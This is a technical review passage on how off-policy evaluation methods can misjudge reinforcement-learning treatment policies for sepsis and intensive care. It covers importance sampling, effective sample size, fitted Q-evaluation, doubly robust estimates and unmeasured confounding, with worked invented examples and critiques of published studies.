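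Other studies have reported even smaller effective samples. Pei and colleagues cite a study of the sedative dexmedetomidine with an ESS of 3.33 out of 2,531 admissions. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) reports an ESS of 0.21% for a stroke registry and cites a common rule of thumb that the ESS should be at least 10% of the sample. But the absolute number matters more than the percentage. Ten per cent of 500 patients is 50, which at 21% mortality still leaves a margin of error of 11 percentage points.

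### Why never treating patients scored best

When Gottesman and colleagues evaluated their never-treat policy with weighted per-decision importance sampling, it appeared to outperform every other policy, including the clinicians'.

The never-treat policy gives zero probability to every treatment except "none", so only patients who received neither fluids nor vasopressors keep any weight. These patients were already less ill, and most of them lived. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) also points out that clinicians hardly ever withhold treatment from critically ill patients, so the stays of patients who died, which carry most of the negative rewards, get weights close to zero. The paper avoids off-policy evaluation entirely.

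In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 patients are mildly ill and 200 are severely ill. Clinicians treat half of the mild group, where 5% die with or without treatment. They treat everyone in the severe group, where 50% die, though 90% would die without treatment. Mortality is 14% under current care and would be 22% under a policy of never treating. Only the 400 untreated mild patients match that policy, each with a weight of 2, and the weighted estimate of its mortality is 5%. The policy therefore appears to prevent 90 deaths per 1,000 patients, when it would cause 80 more.

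All 400 non-zero weights are equal, so the ESS is 400, which looks excellent. But Kish's formula measures only how evenly the weight is spread among patients with non-zero weight, so the ESS does not reflect the kinds of patient who are missing.

A more useful check is the average weight over all 1,000 patients. If clinicians sometimes gave every treatment the policy uses, this average should be close to 1. Here it is 0.8, and the missing 0.2 comes from the severe group. When stays are long, the average is erratic, so a value near 1 is only mildly reassuring, but a value well below 1 should worry an evaluator.

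The ordinary estimate, by contrast, depends on how outcomes are scored. If survival is scored as 1 and death as 0, it gives 76% survival for the never-treat policy, close to the true 78%, because the missing patients contribute nothing and so count as deaths. If death is scored as −1 and survival as 0, the missing patients count as survivors, and the same data give a mortality of 4%, when the true figure is 22%.

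Now suppose clinicians had left two of the 200 severely ill patients untreated. Each gets a weight of 100, the average weight returns to 1, and the estimate is correct on average. But the estimate for the severe group now depends entirely on two people. In about one sample in five, at least one of them would survive, and the estimated mortality would be 14% or lower, no higher than under current care. The ESS is now 46, far lower than before, although the estimate is much better.

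A policy might agree with clinicians everywhere except in one rare state, where it gives a dangerous dose that no clinician would give. Every stay that passes through that state gets a weight of zero. The dangerous dose therefore has no effect on the estimate, which comes entirely from patients who never reached the state.

The 25 usable patients in Gottesman and colleagues' study also had short stays, averaging 3.7 steps (about 15 hours) against 13 steps for all patients. At 70% agreement per step, a four-step stay has a 24% chance of matching throughout, while a 20-step stay has a 0.08% chance. A long stay that does match usually gets a much larger weight, which would correct the imbalance in a big enough sample, but a sample of 25 patients may include no long stays. Harms that build up slowly, such as fluid collecting in the tissues over several days, are therefore the least likely to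 appear.

### A good average over poorly covered patients

The patients at greatest risk may be few even when the overall estimate is reasonably precise. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) evaluated a system that recommends fluids, diuretics and vasopressors. For each patient, the system finds the 100 most similar cases and recommends the treatment with the lowest mortality among them. The researchers applied weighted importance sampling to 6,928 MIMIC-IV patients, using a reward that combines survival with changes in an organ-failure score.

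| Patients | System's value minus clinicians' value (95% interval) |
| --- | --- |
| All | 2.97 (1.22 to 4.61) |
| Severe organ failure | 2.37 (−1.28 to 5.37) |
| Very different treatments all plausible | −1.43 (−4.21 to 1.83) |
| Abnormal results in many organ systems | −2.98 (−6.24 to 1.38) |

Someone who read only the first row would approve the system, but in the last two groups its estimate is below the clinicians'. The gap between each of these groups and the remaining patients is statistically significant. The intervals within the groups include zero, so the data don't show whether the system is harmful or safe for these patients. The main text reports no effective sample size for any group, which makes it hard to judge how reliable the intervals are.

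Some outside evidence comes from Sivaraman and colleagues, who selected six complex cases and had five sepsis experts rate every possible treatment. Always following the system's recommendation would have led to a top-rated treatment in 31.8% of decisions, compared with 47.1% for physicians without any advice. The sample is small and hand-picked, and expert ratings aren't patient outcomes. Still, the result agrees in direction with the last two rows of the table, and it suggests that a negative estimate for a subgroup deserves attention even when its interval includes zero.

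### Errors in the clinicians' estimated probabilities

The examples so far use the clinicians' true probabilities in the denominator of the weight. Researchers have only estimates, and small errors multiply across steps. If clinicians choose a treatment 70% of the time and the estimate is 64%, the ratio for that step is about 9% too large. With the same error at each of 13 steps, the weight is about 3.2 times its correct value.

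An error that was the same for every patient would cancel out in the weighted estimate, but errors that differ between mild and severe cases do not. In the invented example with two untreated severe patients, suppose a model estimates the chance of leaving such a patient untreated at 5% instead of the true 1%. Each of their weights then falls from 100 to 20. Even if both patients die, the weighted estimate of mortality under the never-treat policy is 9.5%, well below the 14% under current care, so the error hides the policy's harm.

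Raghu and colleagues measured how errors in the estimated behaviour policy affect the value estimate. They first used a simulated 15-step navigation task in which they knew the true behaviour policy. An average error of only 0.06 in the estimated probabilities could shift the estimated value by more than 50%.

They then compared four models of how clinicians treat sepsis. For 500 test states, they measured the distance between each model's probabilities for the 25 dose combinations and the proportions of physiologically similar patients who received each combination. The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. For a neural network, it was 0.213 in the least ill patients and 0.426 in the most ill. A *nearest-neighbour* model, which counts what clinicians did for similar patients, did better, with 0.129 and 0.199. The comparison favours this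 model somewhat, because the reference proportions also come from counting treatments among similar patients. All four models were less accurate for the most ill patients, for whom a wrong treatment is most dangerous, than for the least ill.

To test whether better probabilities lead to better evaluations, the researchers needed a policy whose true value they knew. They divided real patients into two sets, treated the clinicians' behaviour in the first set as the target policy, and estimated its value from the second. They then compared this estimate with the average outcome in the first set. When they divided the patients at random, the mean squared error was 2.48 with the nearest-neighbour model and 4.04 with the neural network. When they formed the first set only from patients who never received vasopressors, so that the two policies differed noticeably, the errors were 2.04 with the nearest-neighbour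 model and 4.65 with the neural network.

Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018) found in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* that treatment probabilities estimated from the evaluation data often give a more accurate result than the true probabilities, because chance affects which treatments appear in a sample. If clinicians choose between two treatments with equal probability but 60 of 100 patients happen to get the first, weights based on 60% and 40% correct for this chance imbalance, and weights based on 50% do not. A badly fitted model is still a problem, since the estimated probabilities should match the frequencies in the sample, which is close to what Raghu and colleagues recommend.

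Pei and colleagues' imitation policy shows how sensitive the weights are to small differences between policies. Its neural network has the same design as the network that represents the clinicians, but it started from different random values, and a setting made its probabilities somewhat more concentrated. When the researchers evaluated one against the other, the effective sample size was 2.46 out of 500 patients, because small disagreements between the two networks compounded over the stay. An evaluator can run this test on any study. If a copy of current practice has an effective sample size of only two or three patients, the weights are no use for judging a policy that departs from that practice.

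### Confidence bounds as a safety test

One response to small samples is to require strong evidence before approving a policy. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes an algorithm that proposes a new policy only if a lower confidence bound on its value exceeds a threshold chosen in advance. Otherwise it returns no policy. The paper gives three ways to compute the bound from ordinary importance sampling.

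The most cautious way to compute a lower bound on the average return is a *concentration inequality*, a formula that holds for any distribution of non-negative returns. A Student's t-test gives a tighter bound but assumes that the average of the weighted returns is normally distributed. The bootstrap recomputes the average on many random resamples of the patients and takes the bound from those averages. In a simulation with a skewed distribution and 100,000 trials, the concentration inequality never gave a bound above the true mean. The t-test's error rate was below the permitted 5% in small samples and approached it as the sample grew, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5% throughout. Thomas and colleagues caution that the t-test and the bootstrap can both exceed the permitted rate for other distributions.

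In the earlier example, 37 of 3,855 patients match the policy. If 79% of those 37 survive, the same rate as under current care, the concentration inequality gives a 95% lower bound on survival of about 17%, and the t-test gives about 55%. If the lower bound had to reach the clinicians' 79%, the policy would be blocked under either method, even though its estimated survival rate equals theirs.

This is desirable in a gate, since a harmful policy would also fail. But good policies fail along with bad ones, so failing does not detect harm in the sense defined earlier. Detecting harm would require an *upper* bound on the policy's value that is below the clinicians' value, which is just as hard to obtain with so few patients.

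The guarantee also has conditions that hospital records rarely meet. Thomas and colleagues assume that the policy that produced the data is known, but clinicians' treatment probabilities have to be estimated. They also assume that future patients will resemble past ones. Missing support is less of a threat to their method because they rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1, so missing patients pull the ordinary estimate down and the lower bound stays conservative. A bound built on the weighted estimate lacks this protection, as the never-treat example shows.

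Thomas and colleagues search for a promising policy in one fifth of the data and test that single policy on the rest. Clinical studies could more easily follow this rule of keeping separate data for the final test. If researchers instead tested 20 harmful policies on the same patients, each with a 5% chance of passing by accident, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 64%.

### Evaluating only policies close to practice

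The main reply to these problems is that researchers should not evaluate radical policies from records. Gottesman and colleagues recommend policies that resemble what physicians already do and that spread their probability over several treatments. With such a stochastic policy, the estimate doesn't discard a patient's record the first time the physician departs from the policy's preferred treatment.

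The gain can be large. If clinicians again choose a certain treatment 70% of the time at each of 13 steps, and the target policy chooses it more often, the ESS for 3,855 patients would be roughly as follows.

| Probability of the preferred treatment under the target policy | Approximate ESS |
| --- | --- |
| 70% (same as clinicians) | 3,855 |
| 80% | 2,100 |
| 90% | 400 |
| 100% (deterministic) | 37 |

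Moving from 100% to 90% increases the effective sample size more than tenfold. At 80%, there would be enough patients to detect a 5-point rise in mortality, and perhaps a 3-point rise.

Researchers can also build the restriction into the learning. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (2022) describes an experiment on 14,971 sepsis patients that limited every learned policy to treatments with a non-zero estimated probability under the clinicians' policy. The study's own method had the highest estimated value and ESS of those it compared. But a non-zero probability is a weak requirement, because a treatment that clinicians chose once in a thousand times meets it and gives that one patient a weight of up to 1,000. The researchers still report the ESS for each policy, since meeting this requirement does not guarantee enough matching patients.

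Pei and colleagues designed R-LLMC, a recent sepsis policy, so that others could evaluate it. A language model trained to imitate clinicians assigns a probability to each of the 25 dose combinations. The system draws eight candidates from this distribution, and a separate model trained on patient outcomes picks the best. Every recommendation is therefore one the imitation model might have suggested, and the researchers can calculate the exact probability of each dose.

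The policy chose only from the imitation model's suggestions, but it still differed too much from the clinicians. If the imitation model gives a dose a 10% chance and the outcome model ranks it first, the policy recommends that dose whenever it appears among eight draws, which has a probability of $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%. One step can thus produce a ratio of nearly 6. On the 500 MIMIC test patients, the effective sample size (ESS) was 1.9, and one patient carried two thirds of the total weight. At 47% of the recorded steps, the policy's probability for the recorded dose differed from the clinicians' by a factor of more than 20, so the researchers capped the difference at a factor of 20.

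The headline result is nonetheless a gain of 0.214 over the clinicians, with an interval from 0.091 to 0.300. An effective sample size of two patients cannot produce an interval that narrow. Most of the precision comes from the fitted outcome model inside the doubly robust estimate. The bootstrap that produced the interval keeps that model fixed and resamples only patients already in the data, so it cannot add patients whom the policy would harm if the data contain none.

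At the hospital in Beijing, Pei and colleagues blended each policy with the clinicians' own. They used as much of the new policy as they could while keeping the ESS on validation patients at 10% or more at every step and no patient above 10% of the total weight. These checks are sensible, and the researchers applied them without looking at outcomes. The estimated gain for R-LLMC fell to 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. Because that interval includes zero, an evaluator would no longer conclude that the policy beats the clinicians. Blending may not explain the whole drop, since the patients and the range of treatments also differed from those in the first evaluation.

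Evaluating a milder, blended policy is most misleading when harm accumulates. Suppose a policy always gives a large dose of fluid that clinicians never give, and patients are harmed only after three such doses in a row. If the blend follows the new policy 10% of the time, any three consecutive decisions have a one in a thousand chance of all being large doses. An accurate evaluation of the blend could therefore find almost no harm, even though the full policy would harm every patient who stayed long enough to receive three doses.

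A blended or stochastic policy may also not describe what would happen on the ward. Gottesman and colleagues suggest that clinicians could be shown several options and choose among them, which would make a stochastic policy realistic. When Sivaraman and colleagues tried something similar with US critical care physicians, those who saw two or three options chose one of them in only 38.5% of decisions. Treatment would then depend mostly on how physicians react to the advice, and records made before the advice existed don't show that reaction.

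## Model-based estimates: what is filled in where no patient was treated that way

Importance sampling gives no weight to a patient whose treatment the target policy would never choose. Model-based methods keep every patient and predict what would have happened under the policy. Their estimates vary less because they don't depend on the few hospital stays that match the policy. But where no patient received the policy's treatment, the prediction rests on the model's assumptions, which can make a harmful treatment look safe.

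### Running a transition model forward

One approach is to simulate patients. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a two-step procedure. Researchers fit a model of how patients move between states and what rewards follow, then calculate the policy's value inside that model. With a limited number of states, they can estimate the chance of each next state $s'$ by counting:

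$$\hat P(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{N(s, a, s')}{N(s, a)}$$

Here $N(s,a)$ is the number of times a patient in state *s* received treatment *a*, and $N(s,a,s')$ is how many of those times the patient's next state was $s'$. To evaluate a policy π, researchers start from a recorded patient's first state, draw a treatment from π, draw the next state from $\hat P$, and repeat until the simulated patient dies or leaves. The estimate is the average return over many simulated stays.

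If no patient in state *s* received treatment *a*, both counts are zero and the formula is undefined. Researchers then have to use data from other patients, either by merging similar states or by using a regression or neural network that makes a prediction for every combination of state and treatment.

In the earlier never-treat example, clinicians treat half of the 800 mildly ill patients, 5% of whom die whether treated or not, and all 200 severely ill patients, 50% of whom die. Because no severely ill patient goes untreated, the model has to supply the mortality for that case, and the estimate depends heavily on the value it supplies.

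| Assumption about untreated severe patients | Their mortality | Estimated mortality if nobody gets treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They fare like treated severe patients | 50% | 14% |
| They fare like untreated mild patients | 5% | 5% |
| The truth in this example | 90% | 22% |

A regression that adds separate effects for severity and treatment would predict that severely ill patients die at the same rate untreated as treated, because treatment makes no difference among the mild patients. A model that groups all untreated patients together would predict that untreated severely ill patients die at the same rate as untreated mild patients. The first model would therefore estimate that never treating leaves mortality at 14%, the same as under current care, while the second would estimate a large reduction. Both models fit the records perfectly, and they would also fit held-out patients perfectly,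 because clinicians treated every severely ill patient there too.

Small errors also build up over a stay. If the true risk of death is 2% at each of 13 steps and the model estimates 1%, predicted mortality is 12% instead of 23%. *Medical world models* (2026), a review of simulators of this kind, warns that a wrong simulator can amplify bias. It recommends using uncertainty, clinical plausibility and prospective validation to limit any policy derived from a simulator.

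### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) doesn't simulate patients. It estimates $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, the average return of a patient in state *s* who receives treatment *a* now and the policy's treatments from then on. It starts with $Q_0 = 0$ and repeats a regression:

$$Q_{k+1} = \arg\min_{f} \sum_{i,t} \Big( f(s_{i,t}, a_{i,t}) - \Big[ r_{i,t} + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s_{i,t+1})\, Q_k(s_{i,t+1}, a') \Big] \Big)^2$$

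The target, in square brackets, is the reward recorded at step *t* plus the previous round's prediction for the next state, assuming the policy chooses the treatment there. At the last step of a stay, the target is just the reward. The policy's estimated value is the average of $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s_0)\,Q(s_0,a)$ over the patients' first states.

The first round can predict only the reward at the current step, the second also includes the reward at the next step, and so on. If survival is scored only at the end of a 13-step stay, it doesn't affect the estimate for the first state until the 13th round.

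The extrapolation happens in the target. The treatments $a_{i,t}$ on the left come from the records, but $a'$ comes from the policy. If the policy would give a dose that clinicians never gave in state $s_{i,t+1}$, the target still includes a prediction for that dose, and the records contain no patient whose outcome could correct it. The next round then uses this prediction as data for the preceding step.

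### A value better than perfect survival

The sepsis study by Gottesman and colleagues shows how far a model can go wrong. With their rewards of +100 and −100, discounted over an average of 13 steps, the value of a policy under which a proportion *m* of patients die is roughly

$$V \approx 0.95^{13}\,\big(100(1-m) - 100m\big)$$

Since $0.95^{13}$ is about 0.51, current care has a value of about 30, as before, and zero mortality would have a value of about 51. The transition model gave the learned policy a value of about 70.

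Even if every patient survived, the estimated value could reach 70 only if patients also left sooner, because a shorter stay means the reward is discounted less. Solving $100 \times 0.95^{T} = 70$ gives a *T* of about 7 steps, or 28 hours. The estimate therefore implies that every patient survives and that the average stay falls from 52 hours to about 28. Gottesman and colleagues put the implied stay even lower, at under six steps. A reader can reject this estimate without further data by converting it back into deaths and lengths of stay.

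A modest overestimate would be harder to notice. If the model had returned 40, the same formula would imply mortality of about 11%, which a reader might accept as an impressive but believable improvement.

The model's errors matter most where the learning program can exploit them. For example, Gottesman and colleagues' learned policies tended to give the sickest patients minimal treatment. The many deaths among aggressively treated patients lowered the estimate for aggressive treatment, but no such deaths lowered the estimate for minimal treatment. In the invented example, a program using the model in the table's second row would make the same choice, and the model would estimate that this saved lives.

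Gottesman and colleagues also trained a policy that decided only when to intubate patients (insert a breathing tube). It recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did, because it had learned to recognise patients who needed more care and intubation was the only treatment it could recommend. When the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to the available treatments, the overuse disappeared.

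An evaluation restricted to intubation could easily miss this problem. Suppose clinicians usually gave fluids and vasopressors to the patients they intubated. If the model omits these treatments, its estimate of intubation's benefit may include theirs. Adding more patients would not help, because the model would still omit these treatments.

### The learner's own estimate and a separate one

Many learning programs estimate values as they search for a policy, but the final figure usually overstates the policy's value. In fitted Q-iteration, a standard learning method, the target uses the highest predicted value among all treatments in the next state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this maximum includes treatments that never occur in the data, so errors in their predicted values push the targets upwards, round after round.

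Suppose that in some state all 25 dose combinations lead to 60% survival. The survival estimates have a standard error of 2 percentage points for the five common combinations and 10 points for the 20 rare ones. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the 25 estimates will average about 79%, and it will nearly always belong to a rare combination. Pei and colleagues also note that maximisation tends to select treatments whose effects cannot be verified from the records.

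FQE evaluates a fixed policy, so it does not take a maximum over estimated action values. If researchers fit it on different patients from those used to learn the policy, its sampling errors for the chosen doses are not the errors that led the policy to choose them, and this source of inflation disappears. If they fit it on the same patients with the same kind of network, many of the original errors may recur.

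Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much the choice of estimator matters. They used a sepsis simulator, so they could calculate each policy's true value. Simulated patients had four vital signs and possibly diabetes, and could receive any combination of antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. They trained 96 policies with different settings and ranked them with each estimator, using 10,000 further simulated patients. They repeated the experiment ten times.

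| Estimator | Rank correlation with true values |
| --- | --- |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 |
| Transition model | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust, using FQE | 0.64 |
| The learner's own values | below 0.3 |

The study helped establish FQE as a standard check, but it tested all the methods under favorable conditions. Treatments in the main experiment were random, so the data included every treatment in every common state, and nothing that influenced treatment was missing from the data. When the researchers generated data from a nearly optimal policy that explored less, the policies selected using the estimators were somewhat worse. A good ranking also doesn't show whether the top policy is better than current care, since all 96 could be worse.

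In Tang and Wiens's experiment, the transition model underestimated the value of nearly every policy, putting most of them close to zero. Model error therefore does not always favour the new policy. They fitted the model to separate validation data, so the policies had not been selected because they benefited from its errors.

On real records, nobody knows a policy's true value, but different estimates of it can be compared. In the stroke registry analysed in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, the learners' direct estimates were 5 to 131 times the FQE estimates across about 450 training runs. The paper advises against interpreting a direct estimate on its own if it is at least twice the FQE estimate.

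The paper also speculates that published gains of 10 to 32% might shrink to a fraction of a per cent under FQE. The basis for this is weak, because the paper's own checklist shows that the studies reporting those gains used importance sampling or matching, not direct estimates. A large gap between the direct and FQE estimates shows that the direct estimate is unreliable, but not that FQE is right.

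### Why FQE can still be wrong

FQE can fail even when its model can represent the true values exactly. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) attributes this to each regression minimising error over the patients in the records, while the estimate depends on the states patients would reach under the target policy. The paper notes that FQE can fail to converge even with a linear model.

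In a small invented example, severity is 1 for moderately ill patients and 2 for severely ill ones, and the model predicts a patient's return as *w* times severity. Every reward is zero, so the correct value of *w* is 0. The target policy always gives a certain drug. In the records, moderately ill patients who received the drug became severely ill. Clinicians then stopped it, so the records contain no severely ill patients on the drug.

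With a discount factor of 0.95, the target for a moderately ill patient is 0.95 × 2*w*, so the regression sets the new *w* to 1.9 times the old one. An early error of 0.01 grows to about 42 after 13 rounds. Tang and Wiens limited the predictions used in their targets to the possible range of −1 to 1, which prevents values this large. In this example, though, the estimate would still end close to 1, the best possible value, or close to −1 if the early error were −0.01.

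The 2025 paper's remedy is to weight each regression towards the states and treatments that the target policy would produce. This addresses the mismatch for combinations that are rare in the records, but weighting cannot compensate for combinations that are absent from them.

The model may also be too simple to represent the true values. The researchers in the stroke study can't rule this out for their FQE results, and they suggest checking whether several separately fitted models disagree. Their FQE estimates also showed a statistically significant gain over physicians, which disappeared after they corrected for confounding.

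### The doubly robust correction

A doubly robust estimate starts with a model's prediction and uses recorded outcomes to correct it. For a single decision, Jiang and Li give the estimate for one patient as

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \hat V(s) + \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\mu(a \mid s)}\,\big(r - \hat Q(s, a)\big)$$

where $\hat V(s)$ is the model's predicted return under the policy and the last bracket is the model's error for the treatment the patient received. For a whole stay, the calculation works backwards from the last step, with $D_T = 0$:

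$$D_t = \hat V(s_t) + \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}\,\big(r_t + \gamma D_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t, a_t)\big)$$

The estimate for the patient is $D_0$. If the model is good, its errors are small, so multiplying them by large weights adds little noise. In large samples, the estimate is correct if either the model or the clinicians' estimated probabilities are correct, provided the policy's treatments have support. Jiang and Li also require that the patients used for the correction were not used to learn the policy or fit the model.

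Both parts of the doubly robust estimate tend to fail for the same patients. In the never-treat example, clinicians treated all 200 severe patients, so each has a weight of zero and the correction is zero. With the model that predicts 50% mortality for untreated severe patients, the doubly robust estimate therefore stays at the model's 14%, although the true figure is 22%.

Suppose, as before, that clinicians had left two of the 200 severe patients untreated, each with a weight of 100. If both die, the correction raises estimated mortality in the severe group from 50% to 100%, and the overall estimate from 14% to 24%. If only one dies, the overall estimate stays at the model's 14%. Over repeated samples the estimate averages the correct 22%, but even with the model, it still depends on what happens to two patients.

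Researchers often cap large weights to reduce this instability. With a cap of 20, only a fifth of the correction remains, and the estimate averages 15.6%. The policy causes 8 extra deaths per 100 patients, but the evaluation would show only 1.6 because the estimate stays close to the model's too-low prediction.

Gottesman and colleagues saw signs of this in their sepsis data. With a weighted doubly robust estimator, the learned policy appeared better than the clinicians' policy. With weighted importance sampling, which uses no model, the spread was wider and the apparent advantage vanished. They attribute the difference to the model's optimistic bias.

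In the stroke registry, the largest weight was close to $10^{15}$ before the researchers capped the weights at 10. The capped doubly robust estimate of the gain differed by 0.055 from the FQE estimate, which was 0.0069. A disagreement eight times the size of the FQE estimate is a useful warning.

Agreement between two model-based estimates is limited evidence that either is correct, because both models may extrapolate in the same way. Pei and colleagues report that fitted Q evaluation (FQE) supports the gain they estimated with a doubly robust method on MIMIC patients, but the effective sample size was about two, so both results depend mainly on fitted models.

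### Turning a value into a number of deaths

A policy's estimated value means little to a clinician, so some researchers translate values into mortality. *DeepEN* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for a policy that sets calories, protein and water for tube-fed patients in intensive care. The reward is +15 for survival and −15 for death, plus smaller amounts for keeping glucose, phosphate and sodium in range. A doubly robust estimate with FQE put the policy's value at 9.48 and the clinicians' at 8.11.

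Tan and colleagues then grouped the clinicians' patients by predicted return and recorded the proportion who died in each group. Mortality fell as predicted return rose. On the resulting curve, a predicted return of 8.11 corresponds to 22.8% mortality and a return of 9.48 to 18.8%. The paper presents this difference as about 40 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

The curve relating predicted return to mortality shows differences between patients treated by the same clinicians. Those with a high predicted return were mostly less ill at the start. Using the curve to estimate mortality under the new policy requires assuming that raising a patient's predicted return by changing treatment has the same effect on mortality as the patient being healthier.

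The never-treat example shows how this can fail. Let the return be 1 for survival and 0 for death. Under the clinicians, mild patients have a predicted return of 0.95 and 5% of them die, while severe patients have a predicted return of 0.50 and 50% die, so the curve matches the observed mortality exactly. The model in the second row of the table gives the never-treat policy a value of 0.95, which the curve converts to 5% mortality, but 22% would actually die. The conversion adds no information about the new policy, so any error in the value carries over into the mortality estimate.

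In the feeding study, the value could also rise without any change in survival. The researchers scaled the laboratory rewards so that their median total over a stay had a magnitude of about 3. The policy's advantage is 1.37, so better glucose, phosphate and sodium results could in principle account for all of it.

Tan and colleagues point out that the curve gives a mortality of 22.8% under the clinicians' policy, close to the 22.5% observed in the test set. This is reassuring about the curve's accuracy for the clinicians' own patients, whose data were used to build it. The evaluation also ranks random feeding last and places a policy that imitates the clinicians close to the clinicians' own, as it should. Neither result tests the curve on a policy that deliberately departs from practice.

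The margins of error also look too narrow. For a policy based on feeding guidelines, the value is 7.52 ± 0.65 and the mortality is 25.2% ± 1.4. Between that policy and the clinicians, mortality on the curve falls by about 4 percentage points per unit of value, so an uncertainty of 0.65 in the value should give a margin of about 2.6 points in mortality. The published margin of 1.4 points apparently leaves out at least part of that uncertainty.

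*Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar conversion. It estimates hospital mortality of 12.1% under its policy and 14.3% under physicians in a database of 21,595 patients from many US hospitals. But the paper also reports that the same patients' actual mortality was 18.2%. The estimate for physicians is therefore 3.9 percentage points too low, an error larger than the claimed benefit of 2.2 points.

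The 95% interval for the policy's mortality is 12.07% to 12.13%, a margin of 0.03 percentage points either side. Even if all 21,595 patients had received the policy's treatment and the researchers had counted the deaths, the margin would be about 0.4 points.

This policy's reward favours oxygen levels and blood pressure within set ranges, as well as survival. The policy chose large breaths and low pressure at the end of each breath more often than physicians did. For patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, guidelines recommend the opposite, because ventilation can itself injure the lungs. The researchers take this as a sign that the guideline strategy may not suit every ventilated patient. It could also mean that the policy improves oxygen levels while injuring the lungs. The converted mortality figure can't settle the question, because it is calculated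 as if a given return carries the same risk of death however the policy achieves it.

### Uncertainty penalties

Researchers can limit extrapolation by penalising treatments about which the data contain little information. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why this is reasonable. Predictions for unfamiliar actions are more uncertain and tend to have larger errors, which accumulate as the learner reuses them. Tan and colleagues used a common method called conservative Q-learning, which adds this term to the quantity the learner minimises:

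$$\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i,t}\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{a} Q(s_{i,t}, a) - Q(s_{i,t}, a_{i,t})\Big)$$

Here *N* is the number of recorded steps and *K* the number of available treatments. At each step, the term compares the average value of all the treatments with the value of the one clinicians gave. A high value for a treatment that clinicians rarely gave therefore increases the penalty, and α sets by how much. The penalty makes the policy less likely to choose such treatments, but an evaluator still has to check how often it does.

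Pei and colleagues' outcome model makes two predictions for each candidate dose, and their system favours doses for which the two are close. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) describes a check on whole policies. The researchers trained a network to recognise typical combinations of state and treatment, kept the 10% of candidate policies that best matched the data, and chose the one with the highest FQE value. This last step brings back some of the selection effect, but the estimates for the remaining policies should be more reliable.

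These methods can flag a dose that is far from any in the records, or one on which differently fitted models disagree. In the never-treat example, the two wrong models estimate 14% and 5% mortality, and an evaluator would notice the gap. But if the researchers refitted only the first model on many resamples of the patients, its predictions for untreated severe patients would stay near 50%, and the narrow spread would make a wrong estimate look certain.

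A penalty also doesn't distinguish harmful treatments from good ones. If a policy's penalised value falls below the clinicians' because its doses are rare, the lower value reflects a lack of evidence about those doses and doesn't show that patients would die.

*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) used real patient records to calculate bootstrap confidence bounds for the value of every dose combination in each of 200 patient states. It marked combinations that never occurred in the data, so a clinician could see when a recommended dose had no precedent. Yet a policy of giving no vasopressors and at most 100 mL of fluid every four hours had about the same estimated value as the clinicians' own policy.

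One research group's method classed 69.9% of clinicians' recorded treatment choices as worse than its own recommendation, with 99% confidence. The group found that such learning is biased against aggressive treatment. When one state contains patients of different severity, the less ill patients get less treatment and survive more often, so treatment appears harmful. Resampling the same patients reproduces this pattern each time, and the confidence bounds stay narrow around a biased value.

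## Confounding: what clinicians knew and the record does not show

Clinicians notice things that nobody records, such as how frail a patient looks, so two patients with identical records can have very different prospects. If sicker patients get more treatment, as in the data of Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, treatment looks harmful. The opposite pattern is more dangerous when the goal is to detect harm, because a treatment that clinicians give mainly to stronger patients can look protective even if it increases deaths.

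### A harmful treatment that appears to save lives

In this invented example, 1,000 patients share one recorded state. Half are robust and half are frail, but the record contains nothing about frailty. A treatment raises mortality by 5 percentage points in both groups, from 10% to 15% in the robust and from 40% to 45% in the frail. Clinicians don't know that the treatment raises mortality, but they consider it demanding, so they give it to 80% of the robust patients and 20% of the frail ones.

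| Patients | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust | 400 | 60 | 100 | 10 |
| Frail | 100 | 45 | 400 | 160 |
| All | 500 | 105 (21%) | 500 | 170 (34%) |

If clinicians treated everyone, 30% of the patients would die, compared with 25% if they treated nobody. But researchers can see only the last row, where the treatment seems to cut mortality from 34% to 21%. The treated patients did better because four in five of them were robust.

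Every estimator described so far wrongly puts mortality under an always-treat policy at 21%. Clinicians treated half the patients in this state, so importance sampling gives each treated patient a weight of 2, which yields 21%. FQE averages the outcomes of treated patients and produces the same figure. The doubly robust correction is zero because the model's errors for treated patients average zero. Mortality under current care is 27.5%, so the always-treat policy appears to prevent 65 deaths per 1,000 patients, but it would actually cause 25 additional deaths per 1,000.

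The earlier checks do not reveal the error. Survival is the right reward, both treatments are common, the average weight is exactly 1 and the effective sample size is 500. Patients held out from the same hospital would show the same pattern. Collecting more data makes the wrong estimate look more certain. With 1,000 patients, the 95% interval for the apparent reduction in mortality runs from about 7.5 to 18.5 percentage points. With 100,000 patients, it runs from about 12.5 to 13.5, but the true effect is still an increase of 5 percentage points.

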